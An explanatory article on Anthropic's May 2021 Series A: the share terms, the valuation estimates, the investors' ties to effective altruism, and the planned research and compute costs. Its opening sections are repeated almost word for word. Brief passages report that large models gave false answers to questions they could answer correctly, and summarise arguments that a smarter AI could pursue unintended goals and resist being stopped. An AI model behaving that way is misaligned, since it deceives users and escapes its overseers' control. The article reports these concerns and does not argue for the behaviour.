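# Anthropic's $124 Million Series A of May 2021

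## What was the May 2021 round, and what is known of its terms?

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced its first large funding round, which raised $124 million from outside investors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype and had funded AI safety work for years, led the round. Anthropic (2021) listed the other participants as James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt "and others". The company said it would spend the money on research into large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on.

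Anthropic was a few months old at the time. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the laboratory behind the GPT language models, had founded it that year, and according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) all seven still lead it. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei president. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei traced the departure to two beliefs that his group held more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that language models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that the models needed something in addition to scale. The first belief partly explains why a new research group wanted more than a hundred million dollars at the outset.

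Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register its shares for sale to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording comes from the charter as it stood in 2026, and the 2021 text may have differed. Shareholders in such a company have an ordinary claim on its profits, but the board may lawfully give up some profit for the sake of the purpose.

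### How the round came about

The best account of how the deal began is from Forbes, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire") retells it in Russian. In early 2021 Dario Amodei was looking for investors for his new company and approached several people, including Tallinn. The public announcement came at most five months after those first approaches.

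Amodei said in the announcement that he was glad to have "investors that support us in this mission", and that the company expected to focus on research in the near term. Chief executives usually praise their investors in funding announcements, so the first remark is weak evidence of what the investors wanted. The second is more informative, because it means investors knew, or could have known, that the company did not plan to put sales first.

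The Series A was small compared with what Anthropic raised later. In April 2022 the company announced its next round, a $580 million Series B led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $11 billion in total, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), and the Series A made up roughly 1 percent of that. By October 2026 the Series A's share of the total was closer to 0.1 percent.

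### What the investors bought

A Series A is a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. These investors usually receive preferred stock, which carries some rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the largest sum or one of the largest. The other investors normally buy at the same price.

Anthropic's announcement contained no terms beyond the total. The most detailed figures are in Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge records 48,574,420 Series A shares at $2.57 each and a total of $124.62 million, which agrees with the announced $124 million. (Multiplying the two published numbers gives $124.84 million, so the unrounded price must have been a little under $2.57.)

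According to Forge, the Series A shares carry a "non-participating" liquidation preference of one times their price. If someone buys the company or it winds up, the holders can either take back their $124.62 million before the common stockholders receive anything, or convert each preferred share into one common share and take their proportion of the whole. On Forge's figures that proportion was a fifth. If Anthropic had sold itself for $300 million, converting would have brought the holders $60 million, so they would have kept the preference. Above a sale price of about $623 million, converting would have brought them more, so the clause protected them only if the company did badly or moderately well.

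The shares also carry a 6 percent dividend, about 15 cents a share or $7.5 million a year for the whole round. The dividend is non-cumulative, so if the board declares none in a given year, the company does not owe that year's amount later. Anthropic meant to spend its money on research, so this term was close to a formality.

These terms are not unusual. Forge lists the same preference, one-to-one conversion and dividend rate for every later round up to the Series H of May 2026, and it lists them all as ranking equally in a liquidation. Apart from the price, the 2021 investors had the same terms on these points as Amazon and Google had later. Forge's data do not cover votes, board seats or vetoes, which would matter most to an investor who wanted to hold the company to its stated purpose.

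### How much of the company they bought

To turn $124 million into a percentage one needs a valuation. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money, and it also equals the price per share times the total number of shares. The fraction that the new investors own is then

share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation.

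Anthropic gave no valuation in 2021. Forge puts the post-money figure at $623.11 million. Secondary sources also repeat a figure of $550 million, some as pre-money and others as post-money. If it is pre-money, the post-money valuation would be $674 million.

| Reading | Pre-money | Post-money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550 million is pre-money | $550 million | $674 million | 18.4% |
| Forge's estimate | $498.5 million | $623.11 million | 20.0% |
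| $550 million is post-money | $426 million | $550 million | 22.5% |

(Forge's row uses its own total of $124.62 million. With the rounded $124 million the share comes to 19.9 percent.)

The same percentages measure dilution, the fall in an existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. A founder who held 10 percent before the round would have held about 8.2 percent after it on the first reading, 8 percent on Forge's and 7.7 percent on the last. On all three, the investors together took about a fifth of Anthropic and left roughly four fifths with the people who ran it or would come to work there, so that split is more certain than any one of the valuations.

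Forge's number could be too high. Forge says it estimates post-money values from certificates of incorporation. A certificate of incorporation, or charter, sets the number of shares of each class that a company may issue, and normally includes the original price of preferred stock. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives a valuation, but the charter sets only a maximum for common stock, and the company may not have issued all of those shares.

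Forge's figures for later rounds can be checked against Anthropic's announcements. Its amounts for the four classes of Series H shares add up to $65.0 billion, the total Anthropic announced. For the Series B, Forge gives $981.5 million and a date of February 2023, whereas Anthropic announced $580 million in April 2022. Forge lists Google's venture arm among the buyers, so it has apparently put every Series B share into one row, including shares Anthropic sold months after the announcement. For the Series A, Forge's total is within a million dollars of the announced one. I would treat the valuation more cautiously, because $623.11 million is almost exactly five times $124.62 million. The parties may have agreed on 20 percent of the company, as is common in such deals, or someone may have filled a gap in the data with a standard assumption.

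## What was the May 2021 round, and what is known of its terms?

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $124 million from outside investors. This was its first large round of funding. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype and had funded AI safety work for years, led the round. The other participants included James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and other investors whom the company did not name (Anthropic, 2021). The company said it would spend the money on research into large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on.

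Anthropic was a few months old at the time. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the laboratory behind the GPT language models, had founded it that year, and according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) the seven still lead it. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei president. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei traced the departure to two beliefs that his group held more strongly than most people at OpenAI. They thought that language models would keep improving, with almost no limit, as developers put more computing power into them. They also thought that the models needed something in addition to scale. The first belief partly explains why a new research group wanted more than a hundred million dollars at the outset.

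Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for sale to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording comes from the charter as it stood in 2026, and the 2021 text may have differed. Shareholders in such a company have an ordinary claim on its profits but accept that the board may lawfully give up some profit to serve that purpose.

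### How the round came about

*Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"), Forbes.kz's Russian retelling of a Forbes account, says that Dario Amodei was looking for investors for his new company in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. The public announcement followed within five months.

Amodei said in the announcement that he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission", and that the company expected to focus on research in the near term. Chief executives routinely praise their investors when they announce funding, so the compliment is weak evidence of what these investors wanted. The remark about research is stronger evidence, because presumably the company had told its investors the same thing and they bought the shares without a promise of early sales.

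The $124 million was small compared with what Anthropic raised later. In April 2022 the company announced a $580 million Series B led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts the total raised by the end of 2024 at about $11 billion, of which the May 2021 round made up roughly 1 percent. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a total of $118 billion by October 2026, of which the round made up about 0.1 percent.

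### What the investors bought

A Series A is a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The investors usually receive preferred stock, which carries some rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. The lead investor negotiates the terms, including the share price, and usually invests the largest sum or one of the largest. The other investors normally buy at the same price.

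Anthropic announced no terms beyond the total. The details come from Forge, which records 48,574,420 Series A shares at $2.57 each and a total of $124.62 million, in line with the announced $124 million. (Multiplying the two published numbers gives $124.84 million, so the unrounded price must have been a little under $2.57.)

According to Forge, the shares carry a "non-participating" liquidation preference of one times their price. If someone buys the company or it winds up, the Series A holders can either claim their $124.62 million before the common stockholders receive anything, or convert each preferred share into one common share and take their proportion of the whole. On Forge's figures that proportion was a fifth. If Anthropic had sold itself for $300 million, converting would have brought them $60 million, so they would have chosen the $124.62 million. At a sale price of about $623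 million the two options are worth the same. Above that, converting is worth more, so the clause protected the investors only if the company did badly or moderately well.

The shares also carry a 6 percent dividend, about 15 cents a share, or $7.5 million a year for the whole round. The dividend is non-cumulative, so if the board doesn't declare one in a given year, the company does not owe that year's amount later. Because Anthropic meant to spend its money on research, this term had little practical effect.

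These terms are not unusual. Forge lists the same preference, one-to-one conversion and dividend rate for every later round up to the Series H of May 2026, and shows all of them ranking equally in a liquidation. Amazon and Google later invested on the same terms in these respects, though at different prices. But Forge's data do not cover votes, board seats or vetoes, which would matter most to an investor who wanted to hold the company to its stated purpose.

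### How much of the company they bought

To turn $124 million into a percentage one needs a valuation. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money, and it also equals the price per share times the total number of shares. The fraction that the new investors own is then

share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation.

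Anthropic gave no valuation in 2021. Forge puts the post-money figure at $623.11 million. Secondary sources also repeat $550 million, some as a pre-money figure and others as post-money.

| Reading | Pre-money | Post-money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550 million is pre-money | $550 million | $674 million | 18.4% |
| Forge's estimate | $498.5 million | $623.11 million | 20.0% |
| $550 million is post-money | $426 million | $550 million | 22.5% |

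Forge's row uses its own total of $124.62 million; with the rounded $124 million the share comes to 19.9 percent.

The same percentages measure dilution, the fall in an existing holder's stake when a company issues new shares. A founder who held 10 percent before the round would have held 8 percent after it on Forge's estimate, about 8.2 percent if $550 million was the pre-money value, and about 7.7 percent if it was the post-money value. The exact valuation is uncertain, but on any of these numbers the investors together took about a fifth of Anthropic, and roughly four fifths stayed with the people who ran it or would come to work there.

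Forge says its post-money values are estimates based on certificates of incorporation. A certificate of incorporation, or charter, sets the number of shares of each class that a company may issue and normally states the original price of preferred stock. Multiplying that price by the number of shares gives a valuation. The estimate can be too high, because a company may not have issued all the common stock its charter allows.

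Forge's figures for later rounds can be partly checked against Anthropic's announcements. Forge splits the Series H into four share classes, whose amounts add up to the $65 billion that Anthropic announced. For the Series B, Forge gives $981.5 million and a date of February 2023, whereas Anthropic had announced $580 million ten months earlier. Forge lists Google's venture arm among the buyers, so it has apparently combined all Series B shares in one row, including those Anthropic sold after the announcement. For the Series A, Forge's total differs from the announced one by less than $1 million.

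There is more reason to doubt the valuation than the total, because $623.11 million is almost exactly five times $124.62 million. The parties may have agreed on a 20 percent stake, which would be a natural way to strike such a deal, or someone may have filled in a missing valuation by assuming a standard 20 percent.

The $623.11 million valuation can also be checked against the number of shares, which would be about 243 million at Forge's price. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder held about 240 million shares in October 2026. At $14 billion each, that is about $58 a share, roughly a tenth of the $589.01 that Forge gives for the Series H five months before, so Anthropic has probably split each old share into ten. Before such a split, the seven founders' holdings would have been about 168 million shares in total.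 Adding the 48.6 million Series A shares and multiplying by the 2021 price gives a valuation of about $556 million.

This is very close to the $550 million that secondary sources report. The remaining 26 million or so shares in Forge's count could plausibly be a reserve for employees, about 11 percent of the company. The two figures may therefore describe the same deal, with $550 million being a post-money figure that excludes the employee reserve and $623 million including it. This argument is rough because it relies on an inferred split and assumes that the founders' holdings have hardly changed since 2021, though the founders may well have sold shares, given some away or received new ones since then.

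Anthropic (2026) sold stock to the public at $83.00 a share that November. Adjusted for the probable split, the comparable 2021 price would be about 26 cents, not $2.57.

The charter is the natural place to check the issue price. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 33 exhibits to the company's registration statement include five charter and bylaw documents and an investors' rights agreement, a type of contract that usually has a list of the holders attached. Even a confirmed price would not fully settle the valuation, because people differ on whether to count shares set aside for employees but not yet issued.

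### Who put in how much

Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in. Tallinn led the round, and a lead investor's cheque is usually the largest or one of the largest, but it need not cover even half of the round. At Forge's valuation, every $10 million bought 1.6 percent of the company, so if an investor discloses the size of its cheque, its original stake can be calculated.

The "others" are even harder to identify. Forge lists eighteen names for the Series A. Five are the investors Anthropic announced, and a sixth is a duplicate, because McClave appears as both James and Jim. The remaining twelve include the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the venture firm SOSV and Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate technology fund that would be an odd buyer of shares in an AI laboratory. The duplicate suggests that Forge merged several lists without cleaning them. Its entry for the Series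 C of May 2023 also seems unreliable, because it lists FTX Ventures as a buyer six months after Bankman-Fried's exchange, of which it was the investment arm, went bankrupt. Some of the twelve may have put money into Anthropic in 2021, directly or through a fund, but Forge's list is poor evidence that any particular one did.

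## Who were the investors, and how close were they to effective altruism?

Of the five investors Anthropic named, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had clear ties to effective altruism. James McClave had paid for journalism with links to the movement. There is no good evidence that Eric Schmidt had such ties.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape on British and American university campuses around 2010. Many of its early supporters gave to health charities in poor countries, where donors can estimate the cost of saving a life. Part of the movement then turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

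Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how much is at stake, how many people already work on the problem, and whether more money would help. Extinction scores very high on the first question. About eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and far more if one also counts the people who would otherwise never be born. AI became part of this concern because writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would not know how to give a machine much smarter than themselves the goals they intended, and might be unable to stop it once it pursued other goals. Very few researchers were working on this problem in the early 2010s, so extra money seemed likely to make a large difference. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the movement's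 adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

The weak point of this argument is the "one in a million" figure, which nobody can measure. A donor who funds AI research also cannot easily tell whether the money lowered the risk or raised it. Many effective altruists still prefer global health or animal welfare. Some people who fear extinction from AI have nothing to do with the movement, so a history of funding AI safety does not by itself make someone an effective altruist.

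### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn made his money in software. After a physics degree at the University of Tartu, he worked on Kazaa, a program for sharing files directly between users' computers, and its technology later went into Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought, and sat on its board.

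He had also been donating money for about a decade to reduce existential risk. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, with an initial donation of around $200,000, and he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, credits him with more than $1.6 million, including matching funds. Much larger sums have gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that relies mainly on his fortune. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles figures from other sources, puts the fund's grants at $141 million since 2019. It lists $34.33 million in grants for the 2025 round alone, of which 86 percent (about $29.5 million) went to AI safety.

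The movement's main website has carried a profile of Tallinn, and he donates to EA causes. He also reportedly lent about $100 million to Alameda Research, the trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded, and recalled most of it in 2018. The loan shows that he moved in the same circles as some wealthy effective altruists, but it is poor evidence of what he believed. His views on AI owe more to Yudkowsky's writings and the "rationalist" community around them, which overlaps with EA but is distinct from it. He is therefore more accurately described as an existential-risk funder who takes part in effective altruism than simply as an EA investor.

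### Dustin Moskovitz

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he ran until 2025. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the philanthropic organisation Good Ventures. According to Open Philanthropy's profile *Dustin Moskovitz*, they are also the main funders of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest grantmakers associated with EA. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the organisation's spending on technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million for 2024.

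*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article from the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The Times describes Moskovitz as "deeply involved in the effective altruism movement" and as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He also gave money to OpenAI in its early days, before he fell out with its leaders.

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, almost certainly invested their own money in Anthropic rather than money from Open Philanthropy, through which he funds so much else. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic," he told the Times, and a spokesman said that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. This would have made little sense if a charitable foundation had owned the shares from the start. The couple may have bought the shares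 through a company of their own, but any gain still belonged to them until the transfer, nearly four years later.

Longterm Wiki values the stake at $500 million when it changed hands. One could in principle calculate the original investment from this figure, but that requires the share price used for the valuation, which Longterm Wiki does not give. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that now holds the shares.

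### The Center for Emerging Risk Research

The Center is the only organisation on the list and the least familiar name. It began in Switzerland in 2019 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of improving the quality of life of future generations. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The *Macroscopic Ventures* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B among the organisation's past investments.

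A nonprofit that buys shares can put any profit back into its grants, so the Center's investment was closer to charitable money than Moskovitz's. The Center's grants in 2021 were mostly for work on cooperation between AI systems. It committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in early May, a few weeks before Anthropic announced the round. According to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, an older version of the same entry, it promised another $3 million in September for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. It also made grants in decision theory, population ethics and the study of conflict.

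Who funded the Center is unclear. The wiki's edit history on the EA Forum names no donor, but it does contain a striking series of figures for the Center's equity:

| Date | Equity |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million |
| September 2021 | about $550 million |

The July 2022 version of the entry lists the Center's assets at about $200 million. Anthropic shares cannot explain the rise, because the whole Series A was only $124 million. Most of the 2021 equity was in assets that are hard to sell quickly. The timing would fit cryptocurrency, which boomed in 2021 and crashed in 2022, but it would also fit a large gift of shares in a private company. The Center had become several times richer in the months before it invested.

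The evidence that the Center cared especially about suffering is indirect. One of its grantees, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a British charity that began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation and gives priority to reducing suffering. People who hold this view worry that humanity might survive but enormous numbers of beings might suffer, for instance because powerful AI systems fight or threaten each other. This worry would explain the money for cooperative AI. Macroscopic Ventures now also funds work on the welfare of AI systems, and it made around $30 million in grants in 2025. The Center's grants and associations show that it was part of the effective altruism movement, though it belonged to a group within the movement that had its own priorities.

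### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and his fortune comes from its shares. He was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind, in which Tallinn had invested. He also had a long-standing interest in AI policy, and chaired a US government commission on AI and national security that delivered its final report in March 2021.

None of this connects him with effective altruism. Journalists sometimes list him with Moskovitz and Tallinn among Anthropic's early backers, but investing in the same round isn't evidence that they shared beliefs. A former head of Google with an interest in AI had ordinary reasons to buy shares in a company founded by some of OpenAI's best-known researchers. He may have sympathized with the movement, but there is no basis for counting his investment as EA money.

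### James McClave

AI Business may have misidentified one of the investors, James McClave. Its article *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists "Infotech's James McClave", presumably meaning a statistician of that name. *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (Tolan, 2024), a CNN investigation based on tax records, identifies the investor as a James McClave who works at Jane Street, a trading firm in Manhattan.

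There is good reason to believe CNN. McClave and his wife, Emily Berger, who also works at Jane Street, are the officers of the BEMC Foundation, a private foundation that helps fund Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Vox says the foundation's major funder "was also an early investor in Anthropic". Vox had strong reason to find out whose money it was taking, whereas AI Business gave no source for the Infotech connection. A little doubt remains because McClave and Berger declined to comment to CNN.

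McClave's main tie to effective altruism is his funding of Future Perfect, which EA Forum's *Future Perfect* says covers stories relevant from an EA perspective. He was one of its major donors in 2020, and the foundation took over as donor in 2021. Tolan puts the foundation's total giving to Future Perfect at about $2.5 million. GrantExec's *Bemc Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, shows that in 2023 the foundation had $38.5 million in assets and made one grant, which gave Future Perfect $611,527.

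The couple's political causes have received far more money. In 2022 a separate nonprofit they run gave $7.2 million to a group supporting President Joe Biden and another $7 million to one that encourages young people, women and minorities to vote. The tax records do not establish that all of this was their own money. At least one journalist has counted McClave among the effective altruists, but he is not known to have described himself that way. He looks like a wealthy Democratic donor with some interest in the movement, so I would count his investment separately from Tallinn's and Moskovitz's.

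### The founders' own ties

Some of these investors had links to Anthropic's founders through effective altruism before they invested. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who, according to Fortune (2025), co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. So in 2021 Moskovitz put his own money into a company whose president was married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, through which he did most of his giving. If Open Philanthropy had made the investment, Karnofsky would have had an obvious conflict of interest, though Moskovitz and Tuna may have had other reasons for using their own money. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

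InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) ("Anthropic's seven founders have become fabulously rich") reports that Dario Amodei himself took a pledge with Giving What We Can, an organisation linked to effective altruism. Its members typically promise at least 10 percent of their income to charity. He now says he does not consider himself an effective altruist. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he shared a number of the movement's ideas but objected to sorting people into tribes. Daniela Amodei has also said she does not identify with the term.

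I would put more weight on the pledge than on the later statements as evidence of what Amodei thought in 2021, because a pledge costs money. By 2023 the effective altruist label had become an embarrassment, since Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, was facing trial for fraud. Amodei's remarks are still consistent with sharing the movement's ideas about giving but disliking its culture.

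Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. Investors from the movement would have been backing people they already knew, which may be why a company with no product could raise so much from so few investors.

### Seats at the board

Moskovitz became a board observer, according to the Times. An observer may attend board meetings and normally receives the same papers as the directors. He can ask questions and argue, but he has no vote, and companies usually keep the right to send observers out when the board discusses legal advice or a conflict of interest. The position lets an investor worried about safety learn about the company's plans early and object in private, but not block them. It is unclear whether Tallinn had a similar seat, though lead investors often ask for one.

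The Series A shareholders also had the right to elect a director. In 2023 their director was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. The other three board members were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led a later round. Muehlhauser therefore held one of the board's four votes, although Open Philanthropy had not bought any Series A shares. The arrangement was temporary, because Anthropic planned to transfer the right to fill his seat to a trust whose members own no shares in the company.

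### How much of the round was EA money?

Without the individual sums, any percentage depends on guesses. If Tallinn invested $60 million and Moskovitz and the Center invested $15 million each, together they supplied 73 percent of the $124 million. If they invested $30 million, $10 million and $10 million respectively, their share was 40 percent, and Tallinn could still have been the largest single investor. Counting McClave as well would add about 8 percentage points for every $10 million he invested. The unnamed "others" could make the share much higher or lower.

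If "EA money" means money that a nonprofit had set aside for causes the movement favours, only the Center's investment clearly qualifies. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments also count if the term covers any money from people and organisations that take part in the movement.

Under the broader definition of EA money, I think it more likely than not that such money made up over half of the round. Tallinn led the round, so his investment was probably among the largest. The choice of Muehlhauser is further evidence, because shareholders with no connection to the movement would have had little reason to pick an Open Philanthropy grantmaker as their director. But they may have accepted a candidate whom Tallinn or the founders proposed, in which case his seat is weak evidence of who invested the most.

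When Anthropic raised its Series B in April 2022, it again named Tallinn, McClave and the Center among the investors. It did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt.

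## What was the money meant to pay for?

Anthropic wanted the $124 million mainly for computing power and people to use it. Its announcement promised "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems and said the company was hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff. Anthropic published no budget, but its founders gave more detail in two long interviews, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (recorded in 2021) and the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity within effective altruism, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the founders were speaking to sympathetic listeners.

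The announcement named three lines of research: making large models more reliable, building tools to interpret them, and making more use of human feedback.

Reliability was a problem because a language model will respond to almost anything, and its developers cannot test every topic in advance. Dario Amodei gave the example that hundreds of people might use a model for days before anyone asked it about cricket, and until then nobody would know whether it had the facts right. Getting cricket wrong is harmless, but the same model might also turn out to produce answers sympathetic to neo-Nazi views once someone raised them.

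Interpretability researchers try to recover the steps of a model's computation, much as an engineer might reconstruct readable source code from a finished program. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that produce a neural network's behaviour, and even its developers can't follow how they do so.

With human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Anthropic wanted to use these judgments both while developing a system and after releasing it.

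Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to use several methods at once because, if one catches 90 percent of a model's bad behaviour and a second catches 90 percent of the remainder, only 1 percent gets through. But a second method adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first, and in 2022 nobody knew how often the methods Anthropic had chosen would miss the same cases.

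### The case for building large models

The plans went beyond safety research. In the announcement, Dario Amodei said the company wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Daniela Amodei later described work on capabilities as the "central pillar" of the company's research, with safety research wrapped around it. Her brother compared a large model to the computing cluster or the office, something the company needed before it could start on the interesting questions. But a capable language model, unlike an office, is useful to customers and is already most of a product.

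Olah gave the fullest argument for this plan. He thought other companies would keep building larger models whatever Anthropic did. He also thought that large models differ in kind from small ones, so researchers who study small models miss the problems that matter. He said some of the largest models gave false answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Nobody could observe this in small models, because they could barely produce coherent text.

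Safety researchers could wait for others to build large models and then study them, but Olah estimated that this would put them one to three years behind. Even a team inside a company that trains such models might lag by six months to a year if it worked separately from the people doing the training. Large models need special software, cost a lot to run, and are hard to use without help from the people who built them. University laboratories, which often have only a few suitable chips, would be furthest behind.

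Dario Amodei also argued that particular skills can appear abruptly as developers enlarge a language model, even though its average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. He said a model with five billion parameters always failed at adding three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80 percent of such sums right. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, tests on small models will give little warning of them.

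The arithmetic example is good evidence that size matters, and it shows that some safety researchers need access to large models. It doesn't support the founders' further conclusion that these researchers need a new company to train the models. Olah's own example of research that depended on such access, a study of neurons that respond both to an object and to its written name, came from his time at OpenAI. The founders argued that a company devoted to safety could combine the two kinds of work more closely than a safety team inside a larger organisation. That is plausible, but it is a claim about management, and the arithmetic example isn't evidence for it.

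Olah also guessed, for the sake of argument, that safety work might be twenty times as effective with access to large models. Much of his case rests on this figure, because he thought the multiplier mattered more than the share of staff working on safety or the risk of speeding up a race. To people who think deep learning is too dangerous to continue, he argued instead that governments would agree to a drastic slowdown only if they saw compelling evidence of danger, and that researchers would need large models to produce it.

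Dario Amodei conceded that some safety research needs no large models, and named part of interpretability as work that universities could do.

### What the computing cost

An illustration gives a sense of scale. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that several of Anthropic's founders had helped to build, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An A100, the leading Nvidia chip for this work in 2021, manages about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Dividing one by the other gives 2.5 billion seconds, or about 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in a month.

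Prices varied with the length of the contract, so this estimate assumes a round $2 per chip-hour. The run then costs $1.4 million, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $0.7 million. A staff of 40 at an assumed $300,000 each, including taxes and benefits, costs $12 million a year. On these assumptions, repeating GPT-3's training would cost a company a little over a tenth of its annual payroll.

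This figure greatly understates the cost of AI research because it covers only a single run that works the first time. Researchers train many smaller models before a large one, and some large runs fail. They also need chips to fine-tune the trained model and to generate answers for people to rate. A company that reserves a cluster also pays for it overnight and during breakdowns.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was spending "tens of millions of dollars a year" on its cluster. Even $20 million, the least that phrase can mean, would pay for about fourteen GPT-3-sized training runs at $2 per GPU-hour.

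| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-3-sized training run | 700,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 | $1.4 million |
| 40 staff for a year | assumed $300,000 each | $12 million |
| Anthropic's cluster for a year | Olah's "tens of millions" | at least $20 million |

The cluster therefore probably cost more than the staff, particularly in 2021, when Anthropic had only 17 people. Olah compared the company to a biotechnology firm that has to keep buying reagents. The sums were tiny by later standards. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* notes that in November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

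The cluster also shaped hiring. Olah's three most urgent vacancies were for an engineer to keep it running, another to spread large models efficiently across its chips, and a security specialist. Researchers were maintaining the cluster themselves and, by Olah's account, not doing it very well. He reckoned that a good engineer could increase the time it was working by more than 10 percent, which would be worth millions of dollars a year at Anthropic's rate of spending. By March 2022 the company had about 35 employees, and Daniela Amodei said a shortage of engineers was still holding it back.

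### The first papers

Anthropic published work in all three areas within a year of the announcement. Some of it may have started before the money arrived, and nobody outside the company can tell which papers the money paid for.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published in December 2021, tested simple ways of making a language model "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb above, the largest took about 40 percent as much computing as GPT-3. Training all seven would have cost around $0.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, a small part of a year's spending on the cluster.

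Their simplest method was to place a text, called a prompt, before the user's question. It contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt made the models choose better answers on about 200 test comparisons, and it helped large models more than small ones. It made small models worse at writing code but slightly improved the two largest. The tests were rough, since the researchers wrote the comparisons themselves, and the contractors who rated the models in conversation barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the raters' training and incentives.

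They also compared two ways a model can learn from people, by imitating good examples or by learning to tell which of two answers is better. Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer either passes or fails. This result mattered for the company's plans because human feedback usually takes the form of comparisons.

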